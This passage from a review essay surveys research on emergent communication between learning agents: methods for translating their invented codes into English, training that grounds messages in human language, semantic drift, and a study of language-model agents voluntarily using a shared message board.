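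It's also doubtful that the learned bit helped much. On a smaller grid where both agents could see everything, one agent went up 13.5 percent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5 percent after a 1. But when the researchers replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4 to 88.6 percent, and with a restricted view, from 31.9 to 30.3 percent. Hill and colleagues don't report the same test for the larger grids, so the advantage over agents without messages may have little to do with what the bit conveyed.

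The planning messages clearly worked, but it's less certain that they described plans. The agents learned to imagine and summarise their next steps from the same reward for completing the task, and nothing in training specifically rewarded accurate predictions. Hill and colleagues don't report whether a message matched what the sender did next. One could check this by trying to predict the sender's next three moves from its message. One could then give the receiver a message from a round in which the sender headed for the other goal. If the receiver treats the message as a plan, it should change its destination to avoid a collision.

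## Can an invented code be translated into a human language?

Mul and colleagues could make a Learner turn in circles once they knew which message went with which action. A translation should tell people more than that, because it replaces the message with a phrase they already understand. The phrase might match the message by fitting what the sender saw, giving the receiver the same belief, or making the receiver act the same way. In the corridor where the receiver always starts in the middle, "go left" and "the goal is in cell 1" match equally well in all these ways. In other games, a translator may have to accept a worse match of one kind to get a better match of another.

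Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, illustrate the conflict with a game about three shapes. The sender tells the receiver which shape is the target, and the receiver has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. One shape has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, but one, a hexagon, is large and the other is small. The sender's language has a name for each shape, but the receiver's language has only the words "few" and "many".

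Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the receiver a true description but doesn't let it know which lever to pull, while translating it as "few" gives a false description that always leads the receiver to the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues chose translations that preserve beliefs, because they wanted people to understand what agents were communicating as well as cooperate with them.

### Matching beliefs

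The agents' messages, which Andreas and colleagues call "neuralese", were lists of 64 numbers. To compare such a list with an English phrase, they work out what each would lead a receiver to believe about the sender's situation:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b).

Here z is the message or phrase, x_a is what the sender observes and x_b is what the receiver observes. By Bayes' rule, this belief is proportional to p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b). Computing it requires knowing how often the sender would produce z in each situation and how often each situation occurs. The belief is that of an ideal reasoner, so it can be computed even for a message that the real receiver ignores. The method therefore captures correlation between messages and situations, and doesn't establish that the receiver uses the messages.

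The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is

q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) · KL[β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)],

where the sum runs over situations and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL[β ‖ β′] = Σ β(x_a) log [β(x_a) / β′(x_a)].

The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. In the game with the shapes, the divergence between "hexagon" and "many" is one bit, because "many" gives the hexagon a probability of 1/2. For "few" it is infinite, because "few" rules out the hexagon.

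The translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch. In an example from a talk by Andreas and colleagues, the mismatch is 0.2 for "I'm done", 0.5 for "going north", 2.3 for "crossing the intersection" and 9.7 for "after you", so the translation is "I'm done".

A more conventional translator would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where agents send the message. But people may say "not sure" in many situations, so the translator could choose that phrase even though it conveys almost nothing. A translator that matches beliefs would penalize a vague phrase if the message is specific.

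The method can also handle people who describe things differently. Some drivers might report their absolute position and others their position relative to something else. Andreas and colleagues prove that if these groups share no phrases, and one group's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, the method selects only from that group's phrases, however small the group is. If nobody describes the world as the agents do, the method still returns the nearest phrase, and only the size of the mismatch indicates that the translation may be poor.

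### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds, and on a driving game. In the driving game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations on an eight-by-eight grid without colliding. To find out how people would communicate, they paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games using messages of one to three words.

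They then tested whether a receiver could use a translated message to tell which of two situations the sender had been in. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The English-speaking receiver was a simple model trained on data from people. It agreed with real people 83 percent of the time on colours and 77 percent on birds and driving.

| Sender and receiver | Colours | Birds | Driving |
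|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, untranslated | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to model of a person, untranslated | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to model of a person, most frequent phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to model of a person, matching beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, most frequent phrase | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Person to agent, matching beliefs | 73% | 60% | 61% |

Matching beliefs was better in every case. For colours, the translated messages were slightly more useful than people's own words, perhaps because the agents had found a better way to distinguish colours. The bird translations suggest that the agents relied on size and colour. The closest phrases for one message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown".

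The driving messages lost most of their information in translation. The agents identified each other's situations 85 percent of the time, but the model of a person did so only 57 percent of the time. The translator could choose only from short phrases that people had used more than three times, and perhaps none of these expressed what the agents were communicating.

Andreas and colleagues also paired an agent with a recorded human driver, whose moves and messages played back regardless of what the agent did. This tested only translation from English into the agents' code. The pairs completed 67 percent of games with either translation method and 64 percent when the translator chose messages at random. Average reward rose from 1.35 with random messages to 1.54 with matched beliefs, while two agents playing together averaged 1.93. A correct translation therefore made little difference to whether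 the cars arrived, and the experiment doesn't show how well a person and an agent could cooperate if each could respond to the other.

### A guarantee and its limits

In a simplified game with one message and one action, preserving beliefs also limits how much reward the agents can lose. Suppose that the reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the receiver chooses the best action given its belief. Andreas and colleagues prove that if the mismatch is at most D, the average loss compared with a receiver who knows the original language is at most

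√(2D).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the probability of any event differs between the two beliefs by at most √(D/2) on average. A receiver with the translated belief can overrate its chosen action by up to this amount and underrate the best action by up to the same amount. The total loss is therefore at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

With D measured in natural logarithms, a mismatch of 0.005 lowers the reward by at most a tenth of its maximum. Once D reaches 0.5, the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss, because no receiver can lose more than the whole reward. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a D of about 0.69, which is above that threshold.

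Messages that work as orders are a harder test for belief matching, which can distinguish places from directions but not descriptions from instructions. For example, the agents might use the direction code in the corridor where the receiver starts in cell 2 or 4. People who play the same game might say "go left", "it's on your left" or "it's in cell 1". They would use the first two in exactly the same situations, so both have zero mismatch with the agents' message for "left", and belief matching gives no basis for choosing between them. "It's in cell 1" does have a mismatch, because for a receiver in cell 4 the agents' message leaves cell 3 open as well.

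The method can separate these too if the data include blocked routes and the sender's observation includes the obstacle. In effect, it treats an order as evidence of the circumstances in which someone would give it.

Translating messages by matching the beliefs they produce about what the sender sees can fail when the circumstances don't determine who goes first. Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment from equivalent positions. The sender chooses at random either to send A and wait or to send B and drive on. A means "you go first" and B means "I'm going first", but the sender uses both equally often in the same situations. Both messages therefore lead to the same belief about what the sender sees, so a translator could swap them with zero mismatch. The receiver would then hear "you go first" when the sender sent B, and the cars would crash.

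The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that the reward depends only on the two observations and the receiver's action. At the crossing, the reward also depends on what the sender does next. One could treat the sender's intention as part of its situation, but Andreas and colleagues left the agents' memory out of their model of the messages. The translator therefore couldn't detect a plan stored there unless the current observation also revealed it.

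### Translating without paired examples

Andreas and colleagues needed people to play the agents' game to connect both languages to the same situations. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate without this connection. Their sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to find the photograph among ten. Each photograph had five captions written by people. The translator received the agents' messages and the captions, but no information about which ones belonged to the same photograph.

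Training had three steps:

1. Train a language model on a large amount of English.
2. Continue training it on the agents' messages, so that the same network represents both languages.
3. Alternate between two exercises. In *denoising*, the network restores a text after a program has shuffled, removed or blanked out some of its words. In *back-translation*, it translates a text into the other language and learns to recover the original from its own translation.

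None of these steps directly rewards a correct translation. The method can succeed if messages and captions about the same things have similar patterns and the network aligns them. Conditions were favourable here because the captions described the photographs that the agents saw, so subjects such as giraffes and tennis players appeared about as often in the captions as in the photographs.

Levy and colleagues compared four games with different distractors. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, and used the best match among the five captions.

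| Game | Distractors if the target is a giraffe | Correct choices | Entropy of the messages | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | One photograph from each of nine other categories | 78% | 7.7 bits | 9.2 |
| Category | Other giraffes | 71% | 6.8 bits | 7.4 |
| Random | Any photographs | 80% | 7.8 bits | 6.9 |
| Supercategory | Other animals | 77% | 9.3 bits | 6.1 |
| Untrained agents | – | 14% | 14.3 bits | 0.07 |

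These are low scores, but the same procedure scored only 5.7 when Levy and colleagues used it to translate Chinese captions into English. It had fewer Chinese captions than agents' messages to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents' codes are easier to translate than Chinese.

Levy and colleagues conclude that more varied scenes make a code easier to translate. When each distractor comes from a different category, a message about the category is useful, and captions also tend to name the main object. If all the photographs show giraffes, the agents may instead describe the camera angle, the background or the size of the giraffe.

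The scores only partly fit this explanation. The game with only giraffes came second, which Levy and colleagues attribute to its simpler and more predictable messages. Random photographs usually come from different categories too, so it isn't obvious why the game that used them scored 2.4 points less than the best one. Each game's average is based on three codes. The subject of the messages and their variety both seem to matter, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

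Contrary to expectation, codes with higher positional or bag-of-symbols disentanglement, in which each position or symbol mostly encodes one attribute, tended to get lower translation scores. Levy and colleagues suggest that such messages may contain more detail, which is harder to translate.

### Fluent but wrong

In the test with Chinese, the system translated a caption about two zebras on a grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The language model has learned how captions are usually written, so it can produce a fluent caption that doesn't match the picture, and a reader who sees only the English can't spot the mistake.

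Translations of the agents' messages contained similar errors. For a photograph of a table with a laptop and a second monitor, the translation was "A table with a laptop and a mouse." In other translations, a truck became a bus and a black shirt became a blue one. Levy and colleagues took these examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are probably worse.

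A translator that always produces a full caption has to invent some of the details. The messages have an entropy of 7.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 220 equally likely messages, which is not enough to specify the people, objects, colours and actions in a varied collection of photographs. Even the main object is often uncertain. In a separate test with photographs that each showed a single kind of object, only 23 percent of messages appeared with one broad category, such as animals, more than 90 percent of the time.

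CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, can be used to check the translations against the photographs. Translations from the best game scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages. By this measure, they closed a little under a third of the gap between the untrained agents and the human captions. The four games' scores, from 0.176 to 0.191, are too close to rank.

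The untrained agents are also a rather easy baseline to beat. None of the word sequences that Levy and colleagues counted in the untrained agents' translations appeared in the training captions, so the text was probably not even normal English. A better baseline would shuffle the fluent translations among the photographs. If "a man riding a skateboard" fits the original photograph no better than a random one, the translation reflects only what captions are generally like.

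Levy and colleagues propose that future work also check translations by translating a message into English and back, then testing whether the receiver can still find the photograph. This would show whether the English retained the information, but not whether the words were correct. For example, a translator that always swapped the words "zebra" and "elephant" would reverse the mistake when translating back, so the receiver could still find the photograph.

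Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analyse when plausible English is enough to identify the right translation. In one of their models, each sentence states which animal eats which. If the Welsh word "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, "siarc" probably means "shark". The translator considers all ways of matching the words and chooses the one that makes the sentences most plausible. Its error is at most on the order of

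log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things the target language can name, r is the number named in the source language, d is the average number of connections per thing, m is the number of sentences, and α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts. More sentences reduce the second term but not the first. If two animals have the same pattern of connections, a translator can't tell their names apart, however much text is available. Richer languages are easier to translate, because a wrong translation is more likely to produce something absurd eventually.

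Small codes can be hard to translate from transcripts alone. In the two-door game, the food is equally likely to be on either side, so every transcript fits A meaning "left" as well as it fits A meaning "right". An outsider has to look behind the doors to tell which is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

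Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, are more optimistic. They argue that for sufficiently complex languages, researchers may be able to evaluate a translator from its English output alone, without interaction or observations. This could be valuable for studying whales, but invented codes are often very simple, and researchers can usually record everything the agents see.

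### Messages without their situations

Such records don't always accompany the messages. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 sets of messages from published systems so that researchers can study them without getting old programs running. The systems include referential games, a game of deception, and two navigation systems that supply 38 of the sets. Each line of data contains the messages from one round as a list of numbers.

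Boldt and Mortensen trained language models on each of the collection's very different sets of messages and measured how much this helped the models learn human languages afterwards. Most sets helped slightly, but much less than text in another human language. Sets with higher entropy generally helped more, but how much a set helped was a poor guide to how well the agents did at their own task. The least helpful set, from a navigation game, consisted almost entirely of two repeated symbols, yet the agents using them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

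The collection doesn't include the states that prompted the messages. As Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge, this rules out measures such as topographic similarity. It also rules out measuring the mutual information between messages and goals, or using the belief-based method of Andreas and colleagues. For navigation, there is no way to tell whether a symbol corresponds to a place, a direction or a move.

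Programs can still recover some of a code's structure. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* compares programs that search for word-like units in artificial languages whose correct units are known. A program given only the messages found the units about as well as one also given their meanings. But only programs given the meanings could produce a dictionary, and someone first had to divide each meaning into parts.

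Boldt and Mortensen also published the code that generated each set, so a researcher could run the agents again and save the states, observations and actions alongside the messages. These records would be enough to measure what the messages correlate with. Testing whether a receiver relies on the messages would still require experiments with the trained agents.

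## Can training make messages refer to things people recognise?

Researchers can change the training so that the agents' code is about familiar things from the start, rather than translating the finished code into the nearest English. This can take a lot of intervention. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), agents mastered a question-and-answer game with codes that people couldn't follow, and they developed a readable code only after the researchers had ruled out most of the alternatives.

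### Fewer symbols and no memory

The game used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the asker, had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the asker knew which two. The asker sent a symbol, the answerer replied with another, and after a second exchange the asker guessed. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest:

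| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has a memory | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Guessing would get both attributes right about 6 percent of the time.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a name for the whole object. The pair 14 and 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did the pair 40 and 1. The agents had no agreed names for new objects.

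The asker used its first symbol to tell the answerer which two attributes it needed. The answerer then used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply meant nothing without the first. The agents didn't give each attribute and each value its own symbol, although three question symbols and twelve answer symbols would have been enough to do so.

In the last condition, each question symbol stood for one attribute. The reply 1 always meant "blue" after the question about colour and "triangle" after the question about shape. When the agents made mistakes on new objects, the asker usually asked the right questions but the answerer gave a wrong value.

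These restrictions leave almost no other code that works. Two replies with four options each can distinguish exactly 16 cases, just enough for the two values the asker needs. An answerer without memory gives the same reply if it gets the same question twice, so the asker needs two different questions for each pair of attributes. Three question symbols allow only three pairs of questions, one for each pair of attributes. Each question therefore has to serve two pairs of attributes, such as colour and shape or shape and style, and its answer can depend only on the attribute they share. (This assumes that the asker doesn't choose its second question based on the first answer.) The researchers could force this outcome because they knew how many attributes and values there were, but it is hard to see what the right numbers would be for photographs.

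### Describing sets of things

A quirk of one picture is often enough to identify it, but it's less useful for describing a group. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, therefore gave the sender several targets that shared a concept, such as "red triangle", mixed with distractors. The receiver had to decide which of its own pictures fitted. In the set game, both agents saw the same pictures, and in the concept game they saw different examples of the same concept. The researchers compared these with a game about a single item, using pictures of shapes and photographs of birds. Guessing would be right half the time:

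| Pictures and game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Entropy of messages for a given concept | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, single item | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Shapes, set | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Shapes, concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds, single item | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds, set | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Birds, concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

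Scores in the last column range from 0 to 1 and are adjusted for chance. In the concept game, senders usually had one message for red triangles, while senders in the single-item game used many different ones.

The single-item messages could have been meaningful despite their variety. A sender that also reported the triangle's position or exact shade would score badly on both measures, since they count only information about the concept. However, agents trained on single items did poorly at the other games, whereas agents trained on sets or concepts could also handle single items. This suggests that the single-item messages relied on peculiarities of the pictures.

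Larger sets also made similar concepts more likely to get similar messages. But the agents learned to communicate about concepts that the designers had already chosen and used to sort the pictures.

### An adversary that paints forgeries

Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, examined how much of this help agents need. Each picture showed a cube or sphere that was large or small, red or blue, at the top or bottom, and on the left or right. This makes 32 categories, but pictures in the same category could differ in details such as the background's shade of grey.

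The receiver chose between the picture the sender had seen and another from the same category, which tested whether messages were about the category or the particular picture. *Abstractness* is twice the probability that the receiver gives to the other picture. A value of 1 means the message gives no reason to prefer the original, and a value near 0 means it singles the original out. *Category success* is the probability that the receiver chooses a picture from the right category over one from a different category when the original isn't available.

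| Receiver's target | Distractor | Category success | Abstractness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another picture from the category | From a different category | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| The sender's own picture | From a different category | 0.992 | 0.853 |
| The sender's own picture | Any picture | 0.771 | 0.511 |
| The sender's own picture | Any picture, plus a forgery | 0.768 | 0.594 |

The second row surprised the researchers. The agents could have relied on the shade of the background, and they first learned to communicate about particular pictures, but with longer training they gradually shifted to the categories. This can't be a general rule, because Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, which succeeded on random noise, had also trained on pairs from different categories. The pictures here were much simpler, and the agents' vision networks had already been trained to reconstruct them.

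The forgeries in the last row came from a third agent, the adversary, which read the sender's message and painted a picture to fool the receiver. If a message conveys only a shade of grey, the adversary can paint any scene on a background of that shade. The sender therefore benefits from giving the receiver information that is harder to fake.

The adversary raised abstractness, but category success didn't improve. Classifiers given the messages recovered the object's size and position more accurately than before, and its colour and shape less accurately. The adversary therefore seems to have discouraged some picture-specific details without making the messages more informative about the category overall. Its advantage is that it needs no category labels.

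### Messages that have to describe the sender's view

Other researchers kept the game and changed what the sender learns from. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) tied each message to the sender's own observation. The sender's network condensed its observation into 128 numbers, then turned these into a short string of discrete symbols. A decoder reconstructed the 128 numbers from the string, and the sender learned to produce strings that made the reconstruction more accurate. Rewards from the task taught agents how to act on messages but didn't directly teach them what to send.

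In one game, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, although each could see only the nine cells around itself. In another, three agents searched a larger grid for a goal, and in a third, each of two agents had to tell the other what kind of image it had seen:

| Messages | Doors, average reward | Search, average steps | Images, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 169 | 0.08 |
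| Learned from reward | 0.17 | 185 | 0.10 |
| Learned from reconstruction | 0.98 | 104 | 0.35 |

When Lin and colleagues trained the sender on rewards as well as reconstruction, performance fell in two games and stayed about the same in the search. They suspect the sender got confusing feedback because the rewards were only loosely related to what it saw.

This method makes messages depend on the environment, but it doesn't ensure that people can understand them. In the game with doors, some clusters of messages corresponded to situations that people would recognise, such as "the red door is open". But the objective only requires messages to preserve the network's own summary of its view, whatever that contains. Each agent also develops its own code. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that agents report what they see indiscriminately. If the channel is narrow, information about a large but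 irrelevant wall might leave no room for a small but important door.

### English words with other meanings

Training agents to produce something that looks like English might make their messages readable. Havrylov and Titov (2017) tried this in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, using a game where the receiver had to find a photograph among 128. They trained a language model on captions of other photographs and penalised the sender for messages to which the model assigned low probability. This encourages messages to resemble English captions statistically, but it doesn't tie any word to its usual meaning.

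If the sender swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the receiver can learn that convention as it could the correct one. "A blue bus on a street" is also about as plausible as "a red bus on a street", so neither the language model nor the reward gives the agents a reason to prefer the correct words. Havrylov and Titov call this a "weak form of grounding" and warn that the word "red" may not refer to the colour red.

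The penalty made the messages more like English in one respect. When the researchers removed the most important word from a message, the receiver's confidence in the target fell by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.19 for agents without the penalty and 0.29 for a receiver trained on real captions. Some words evidently carried more of the content than others, as nouns do in English. But this test only measures how information is distributed across words, so a code with "red" and "blue" swapped would get the same score.

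Havrylov and Titov's other method addressed meaning directly by also training the sender to reproduce people's captions of particular photographs. Lazaridou and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea when they taught their sender to name things. A sender that has learned to say "dog" for dogs can already use that word to single out a dog in the game.

### Learning from descriptions

Agents that move around need descriptions of their own situations, which people rarely write down. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, got them from large language models that played a text version of the same task. For each combination of observation and action, they recorded what a language model had said and converted the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their agents also sent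 lists of numbers, and training penalised the difference in direction between the two:

L = Σ [1 − cos(c, h)].

Here c is the agent's message, h is the embedding of the language model's sentence in the same situation, and the sum runs over agents and time steps. The agents learned from the task's rewards at the same time. A message's translation is the sentence whose embedding is closest to it. Li and colleagues report that the method maintained performance, sped up learning and helped agents work with unfamiliar teammates.

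The receiver might respond to something other than the closest sentence. Two messages could both be closest to "prey to the north" but differ slightly, and the receiver could have learned to act on that difference. Each agent also receives the average of all the messages, which may not be close to any sentence. One could test the translation by replacing every message with the embedding of its closest sentence. If the receiver's behaviour changed, the original message must have conveyed something the translation left out.

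In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making agents send actual words. The researchers wrote a program that describes the relevant parts of an observation in a tiny language. For example, it gives the location of a prey as north, south, east, west or centre. The sender learned to produce the program's description of its own observation. The receiver learned to form similar internal representations of descriptions and observations that matched, and different ones of those that didn't. The sender and receiver therefore learned from the same definitions, while rewards determined how agents acted.

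These agents outperformed agents with invented codes, including versions of Lin's and Li's methods, in five tasks. The comparison may be unfair to Li's method, since its messages had only four numbers here. The higher rewards don't prove that the words were useful as messages. Agents that learned the language but couldn't communicate did better than agents that had never learned it, so learning the language seems to have improved how agents represented their surroundings.

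A more direct test is to send the agents words by hand. In an empty grid, they were generally more likely to move north when told that prey was in the north, and likewise for the other directions, though the effect of "west" was less clear. This shows that the messages influence the receiver's movement, but "prey north" could still work as "go north". If "north" names part of the grid, an agent already at the top edge should search sideways instead of trying to go up.

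### Semantic drift

Agents can also start with the right meanings and lose them later. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with a relay of two translation networks. The first translated French captions into English, and the second translated the English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then trained the pair further, rewarding the first network when its English helped the second produce the correct German. They scored both steps with BLEU against human translations:

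| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, with no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, and the English has to match a picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, and the English has to be plausible | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both learn, with both constraints | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Without constraints, the German improved while the English got much worse. One constraint used a language model trained on photo captions to keep the English plausible. The other used a separate network to score how well the English matched the photograph that the French caption described.

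Plausibility helped far more here than one would expect from the "red" and "blue" example, probably because these networks already used English words correctly. To swap two words, both networks would have had to change together for no benefit, whereas agents that start from scratch have no reason to prefer either convention. BLEU may also miss some of the remaining drift, because one wrong noun in a long sentence barely affects the score.

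*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages stop being well-formed English. In semantic drift, they no longer fit what they should describe. For example, *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found a sender that used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, sender and receiver have adapted to each other, so a person would interpret a message differently from how the sender expects. For instance, "a dog" might be true of two pictures, but the receiver may have learned that the sender uses it only for the one with the larger dog. Checking messages against pictures would not detect this.

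One remedy is to alternate between playing the game and training on more human examples. Some versions keep the sender fixed during the game. Another remedy is to repeatedly train new agents on the language of earlier ones. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) recommends training on several tasks. This makes sense because a private meaning that works in one task may cause mistakes in another, where the ordinary meaning would still work.

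### What readable messages cost

Lee and colleagues' constraints improved both the English and the German, so making messages readable doesn't always reduce performance. But Havrylov and Titov's agents found the photograph 95.7 percent of the time without the penalty and 52.5 percent with it. A receiver trained on real captions also scored 52.5 percent. People don't write captions to distinguish a photograph from 127 others, so a code that resembles captions may leave out details the receiver needs.

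Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, found a conflict between human and artificial listeners. The training aimed to make messages predictable from what the sender had observed and what the listener would do. This objective has two parts:

H(M | A, T) = H(M | T) − I(M; A | T),

where M is the message, A is the listener's action and T is what the sender has observed and done. To reduce the first part, the system asked people for descriptions whenever its uncertainty about what to say exceeded a threshold. To increase the second, it rewarded words that changed the listener's action. In a game with two pictures, lower thresholds meant more human descriptions:

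| Threshold for asking people | Success with human listeners |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 50% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 20 | 86% |

Artificial listeners showed the opposite trend and did best, at 77 percent, with a threshold of 40. Wu suggests that more lessons kept changing the sender's language while the listener was learning it. If so, the listeners did worse because they were trained at the same time as the sender, not because of English itself.

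In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), Du, Wu and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between performance, short messages and readability. They combine Lin's reconstruction with Li's alignment to language models, and also encourage agents in the same round to send similar messages. They report better results than earlier methods on all three. But they still give alignment less weight in a game about catching prey than in a search-and-rescue task, to favour performance in the prey game.

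These results suggest that human language helps when agents struggle to find any shared code, as in the games with doors or prey. It is more likely to hurt when agents can easily invent a code that carries more relevant detail than people's descriptions. People can also learn the agents' code. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, found that people did so faster and better when the symbols were based on learned prototypes than when they had no built-in relation to one another.

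### Do one-way roles produce only orders?

In many of these games, one agent only sends and the other only acts. The sender benefits from a message only through what the receiver does, and it never has to act on a report itself, so one might expect it to learn only orders, even if the words resemble descriptions. Peters and colleagues describe communication between individuals as mutual influence, which a one-way channel doesn't allow.

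Kottur and colleagues' first condition is a counterexample. The answerer ignored the questions, so communication was effectively one-way, but its replies described the whole object. It couldn't tell the asker what to guess because it didn't know which attributes the asker needed. In the second condition, it learned this from the first question and then gave only the two relevant values. How much the answerer described depended on what it knew about the asker's task. Unger and Bruni relied on the same principle when they hid the receiver's instructions from the sender in their grid worlds.

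The training objective also affects whether messages work as orders or descriptions. Wu's method rewards messages for changing the listener's action, which favours orders even if the words come from human descriptions. In a game set in simulated houses, two agents had to enter a room at the same moment. They learned to say "I am at the door of the target room" and to enter when they had both said and heard it. The sentence is a description, but it could have worked as "go in now". Lin's senders learn to describe their view whether or not the receiver needs it. The receiver may still treat "the red door is open" as an order to open the blue one.

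Letting every agent both send and receive doesn't guarantee that messages refer to things people recognise, either. Two agents can take turns giving each other orders, and, as in the game with fruit and tools, each may use a code that it couldn't understand itself. Lin's and Toquebiau's agents all had both roles, but their objectives also rewarded description, so the effect of the roles can't be separated from that of the objectives. An experiment could isolate it by training pairs with fixed roles and pairs that swap roles on the same navigation task, with the same information and rewards. Moving the receiver after each message would then show whether the pairs that swap roles are more likely to treat messages as referring to places.

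## Do the same questions arise for language-model agents?

Language-model agents start with a human language whose words already have public meanings, so researchers don't have to work out from scratch what "drawer" could stand for. But they still have to find out whether a message matches the agents' environment and whether the agents use its words in the ordinary way.

A message can fail either test and still pass the other. Suppose one agent writes "the key is in the drawer" when the key is on the shelf. If the sender made a mistake, its partner will look in the drawer and find nothing. If the two agents have come to use "drawer" to mean the shelf, the partner will find the key, and only an outsider will look in the wrong place. The second case is semantic drift, which can occur when training rewards only task success. Agents that read each other's messages without further training probably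 have less opportunity to develop private meanings, though they could still agree on code words during a conversation.

In some recent systems, language models pass each other internal lists of numbers instead of words. These messages have no public meaning, so researchers again face the problem of interpreting an unfamiliar code.

### A message board that agents didn't have to use

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of the same model the same eight hidden mathematical functions, without telling them that they shared the functions. The agents had to predict the functions' outputs. They could choose inputs and observe the results, but only eight times per function in the main comparison. The prompt mentioned a shared message board and the tools for using it, but it didn't mention other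 agents or ask for communication.

Sharing could help a lot, because five agents with eight observations each have up to 40 observations of every function between them. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and always predicting zero gives about 0.5. These are the results for 6 of the 13 models:

| Model | Score without a board | Messages per run | Change in score with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
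| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |

Luna and three other models never posted, and their scores hardly changed. Merely announcing a board therefore doesn't seem to improve performance.

The agents generally wrote more when they shared more functions. With 16 observations per function, Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading another agent's message, whether or not they shared any functions. After that, they posted 7.7 messages if they shared none and 31.8 if they shared all eight. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 observations per function. With 32, some agents decided that their own data were enough.

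Reading followed a different pattern from posting. When all functions were shared, the percentage of Sol agents that read at least one message from another agent was 46 percent with 4 observations per function, 80 percent with 16 and 46 percent with 32. For Fable, it was 30 percent with 4 observations, 4 percent with 8 and zero with more. Fable agents typically checked an empty board, solved the task alone and posted a summary at the end, which may have been accurate but which few agents read.

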